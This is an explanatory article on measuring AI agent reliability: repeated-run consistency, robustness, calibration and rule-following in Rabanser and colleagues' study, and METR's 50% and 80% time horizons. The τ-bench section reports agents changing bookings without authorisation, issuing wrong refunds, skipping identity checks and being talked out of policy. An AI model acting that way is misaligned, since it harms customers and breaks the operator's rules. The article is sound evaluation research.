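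Recent models still vary considerably from one attempt to the next on harder tasks. *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering tasks, includes three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 with the same software. The model's average scores were 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%, but its results on individual tasks varied widely.

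## AI agents run repeatedly on the same tasks

An AI agent can get about the same score each time it takes a test but complete different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks to see whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. Over two years, accuracy rose rapidly, but their overall measure of reliability rose only slightly. Part of the difference is due to how they built that measure, but even the newest agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt.

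### Fifteen models and 191 tasks

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their release dates ran from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each worked through two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty, in which an agent searches the web, works with files and combines what it finds.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and issues refunds or changes bookings in a database. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

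Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered interfaces, for example by renaming fields or changing date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and on τ-bench a language model checked the record for broken rules.

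The researchers set the temperature to zero in every model that had this setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The answers still varied, because factors such as how busy the server is cause tiny rounding differences in the computation.

### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of an agent's runs that succeed on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either 1 or 0, which is p(1 − p) and can be at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

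| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that two runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 42% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more accurate, but its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. If it then improves to solving the task every time, its consistency returns to 1. Outcome consistency is 0.36 at success rates of both 20% and 80%, whereas error-incoherence rises steadily with an agent's success rate on a software test.

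The measure can distinguish two agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always completes the same seven tasks out of ten scores 1, and one that completes each of the ten tasks on 70% of attempts scores 0.16. If the second agent tries a task five times, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 17% chance of succeeding every time. For the first agent, both figures average 70% across the ten tasks.

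Five runs per task give only a rough estimate of p, and the error tends to raise the score. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because chance produces uneven results such as four successes and one failure. The formula is new to the final version of the paper, in which Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version. Consistency scores quoted from that earlier version may therefore be wrong.

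### What improved and what did not

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome in repeated runs | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Same actions in repeated runs | Similar kinds of action, but in varying order |
| Same cost in repeated runs | Highly variable, especially on GAIA |
| Accuracy after rewording | Varied widely between models, with modest gains in the latest |
| Accuracy with failing tools or changed interfaces | Close to normal for most models |
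| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models |
| Telling successes from failures | Generally better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Following rules, on τ-bench | Far fewer violations in recent models |

Most agents coped with a tool that returned an error, but some did noticeably worse when a customer phrased the same request another way. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising, since only the broken tool is a real obstacle. The tool failures may have been too easy, though. They covered only some of the changes agents face in practice, and an agent can often deal with a failed request by sending it again.

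Agents also got better at stating how likely they were to have succeeded (calibration), and the Claude models did particularly well. On GAIA, however, agents' confidence did not get better at separating the tasks they had completed from those they had failed, and in some of the newest models it got worse. This is measured by pairing each success with each failure and taking the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A user who wants to check only the doubtful results needs this share to be high, even if the agent is well calibrated.

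On τ-bench, the researchers looked for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authorisation, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify a customer's identity, and letting a customer talk the agent out of following a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common. Serious violations were rare, but one exposure of private data can do more harm than many small mistakes.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. The consistency formula could also explain this result, because a small model that fails a task every time gets the maximum score, while a larger one that solves it on half of its attempts gets zero.

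Results by difficulty are compatible with this second explanation. The researchers had expected tasks of medium difficulty to be the most variable, but on GAIA consistency usually either rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder. Consistency would fall with difficulty for a strong agent that nearly always solves easy tasks and solves hard ones half the time, and rise for a weak agent that solves easy tasks half the time and hard ones never. Measuring how much of the pattern this explanation accounts for would require comparing models on tasks where their success rates are similar.

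### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues base their main finding on an overall score, the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Several features of the score make it likely to rise slowly even if agents become more dependable.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave rule-following, one of the areas that improved most, out of the score. They report it separately, under safety, because an average could hide rare disasters. Robustness is an average of three ratios, and two of them (for failing tools and for changed interfaces) were already near their maximum. If both stood at 0.97, raising them to 1 would add less than 0.01 to the overall score. Accuracy had much more room to rise, so comparing the slopes of the two lines is a poor way to judge how fast either is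 improving relative to what is possible.

The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, may also have made the newer models look less reliable. Users can't change it on reasoning models, so the researchers left those at the provider's default. That default may have added randomness that the researchers had removed from the other models. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the rest, though their gain in reliability was smaller than their gain in accuracy.

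The predictability component of the overall score can rise with accuracy alone. It uses the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks scores 0.79 if it always states 70% confidence, and 0.97 if it states 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, well above 0.79, although its confidence is equally useless for deciding which results to check.

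The overall score combines too many different properties to settle whether reliability lags. The separate results support that claim for only some of them. Agents remained inconsistent across repeated runs, and on GAIA they became no better at telling which tasks they had failed. But calibration and rule-following improved in more capable models.

### Faulty answer keys and a narrow test

Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look less reliable than it is. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and states 90% confidence each time, but the answer key wrongly marks 20 of its successes as failures. Its measured accuracy is 70%, so it appears overconfident by 20 points even though its stated confidence matches its true accuracy.

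Rabanser and colleagues found this pattern when they compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones. On the verified tasks, accuracy was much higher, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, with the largest gain in calibration. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. The consistency result makes sense because an agent that solves a task every time but is marked wrong every time still has a consistency score of 1. Faulty answer keys therefore do not explain agents' low consistency well, but they could explain some of the overconfidence that researchers have reported on other benchmarks.

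Removing the faulty tasks left only 26 in τ-bench. Each makes up almost 4% of the results, so a difference of a few points between two models may be due to a single task. The two benchmarks together cover only a small part of what people use agents for.

Rabanser and colleagues also used one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. A different scaffold might retry failed steps or check the work before finishing, so the results describe a model together with its scaffold. The researchers plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They also caution that the language model that judged rule-following can make mistakes, and that agents may be less reliable in practice, where developers often use a higher temperature to raise accuracy.

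A high score on every measure is not always desirable. An agent used for brainstorming, for example, is not much help if it suggests the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. They add that agents need to be more reliable when they act more autonomously. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant for someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

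### Whether enough capability would make agents reliable

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how they fail. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability will follow once agents are accurate enough. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

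The definition of outcome consistency shows how close to perfect an agent has to be. For a given average accuracy a, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task, so

outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)².

The guaranteed minimum consistency is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%, so accuracy ensures that an agent is consistent only when it is close to 100%. The minimum falls as accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, so agents that are starting to master a difficult kind of task can become less consistent for a while.

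The objection is stronger for a user whose tasks stay the same. If agents go from 50% to 99% on routine refunds, a company that only handles routine refunds gets a dependable agent, regardless of how agents perform on harder benchmarks. For users who give each new agent more difficult work, the reply is stronger. To compare these two cases, researchers need to know how an agent's success rate changes with the length or difficulty of the task.

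### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. According to Rabanser and colleagues, nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure or on the mix of tasks and conditions to assume. The closest measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems.

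METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals to do them, and normally runs each agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

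These horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a 50% horizon of about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models by November 2026 at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong (tdo, 2025), summarised METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's earlier o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%.

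METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on whether any of them were broken. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a fault, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher success rates.

If the 50% and 80% time horizons keep growing at the same rate, agents will become more reliable on tasks of any fixed length, but the tasks they can complete 80% of the time will still be several times shorter than those they can complete half the time. A company whose tasks stay the same will therefore see fewer failures each year, but one that always gives its agents the longest tasks they can complete half the time will still see them fail half the time.

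### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success depends on length. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Success then falls by half with each additional horizon length T:

probability of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T).

With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, an agent succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour ones. The length at which it succeeds with probability q is

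T × ln(1/q)/ln 2.

| Success rate | Length of task, if T is 27 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

To raise an agent's success rate from 90% to 99%, tasks have to be about ten times shorter. An agent that can often complete tasks that take a person more than three days would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

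The model treats a long task as a series of short ones, and failure at any of them as failure of the whole task. An agent would do better on long tasks than the model predicts if it notices and repairs its mistakes, and worse if its early mistakes make later ones more likely.

Multiplying probabilities also requires the failures to be independent. Pan and colleagues warn that this assumption is often false when several agents use the same model, because they tend to fail together. If two agents each miss 10% of errors and one checks the other's work, only 1% of errors get through when their failures are independent, but 10% get through when both miss exactly the same errors.

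### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

GPT-5's horizons do not fit the assumption of a constant failure rate well. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes under a constant rate, but METR reported 25 minutes. For o3, a constant rate implies an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, but METR reported 20. Both agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

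METR's fitted curve has a different shape. It assumes that each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. A curve of this kind through GPT-5's two horizons gives

odds of failure = (t/137)^0.81,

with t in minutes.

| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
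| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

GPT-5's curve gives more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than a constant failure rate would. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon had a curve of the same shape, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours instead of 8.7, and its 99% horizon about 6 minutes instead of 23. These figures only illustrate how much the shape matters, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer agents may have different curves.

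However, two horizons read off a fitted curve are weak evidence about the shape of the data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the data with a different statistical model and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, far more than the gap between 25 and 44 minutes.

Repeated runs are better evidence because they don't depend on the curve. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failure rate were the same for all tasks, its chance of success would be between 40% and 63% on each of them. All six runs would then end the same way on at most 7% of tasks, but METR found this on about two thirds.

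Errors in the task lengths could explain some of this. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, so a task listed as two hours might take 30 minutes or eight hours. But even if every length were wrong by a factor of four, half too high and half too low, a constant rate would make all six runs agree on only about half the tasks.

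GPT-5 therefore found some tasks much harder than others that take people equally long. Such variation can also give the average success curve the shape that METR's figures suggest. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task and has a constant failure rate on each, with a 50% horizon of 20 minutes on one kind and 20 hours on the other. Its average success rate is then 80% at 14 minutes and 50% at 87 minutes. The 50% horizon is about six times the 80% horizon, close to GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 and about twice the 3.1 that a single constant failure rate implies. The agent fails mostly on the harder kind, so a user who could recognise those tasks could avoid many of the failures.

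METR's finding implies that GPT-5's outcome consistency on this group of tasks would be at least 0.67, because it would score 1 on two thirds of them. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 over six runs. GPT-5 may still be unreliable on some of the tasks it completed in all six runs, because an agent with a 90% success rate has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

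Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found another departure from a constant failure rate. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen data better. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside this range. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with a 30-minute horizon would complete 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute ones.

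Human time is thus an uneven scale for difficulty. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons also depends on where they fall on the scale, and can be large if one or both lie where difficulty rises little with human time.

### How far a time horizon applies

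The horizons are uncertain. In a note on their limitations, METR (2026) estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two in either direction, and larger for the strongest models. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the larger collection.

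ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated what happens if the human timings are systematically too high or too low. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the timings by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so it cannot explain why GPT-5's ratio is higher than a constant failure rate implies.

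The kind of work affects the horizon more than any of these errors does. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Its standard tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge its overall quality.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of capability. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has an 8.7-hour horizon at 80% success. If the ratio of 33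 applied to this agent, it would reach 80% success only on research tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes.
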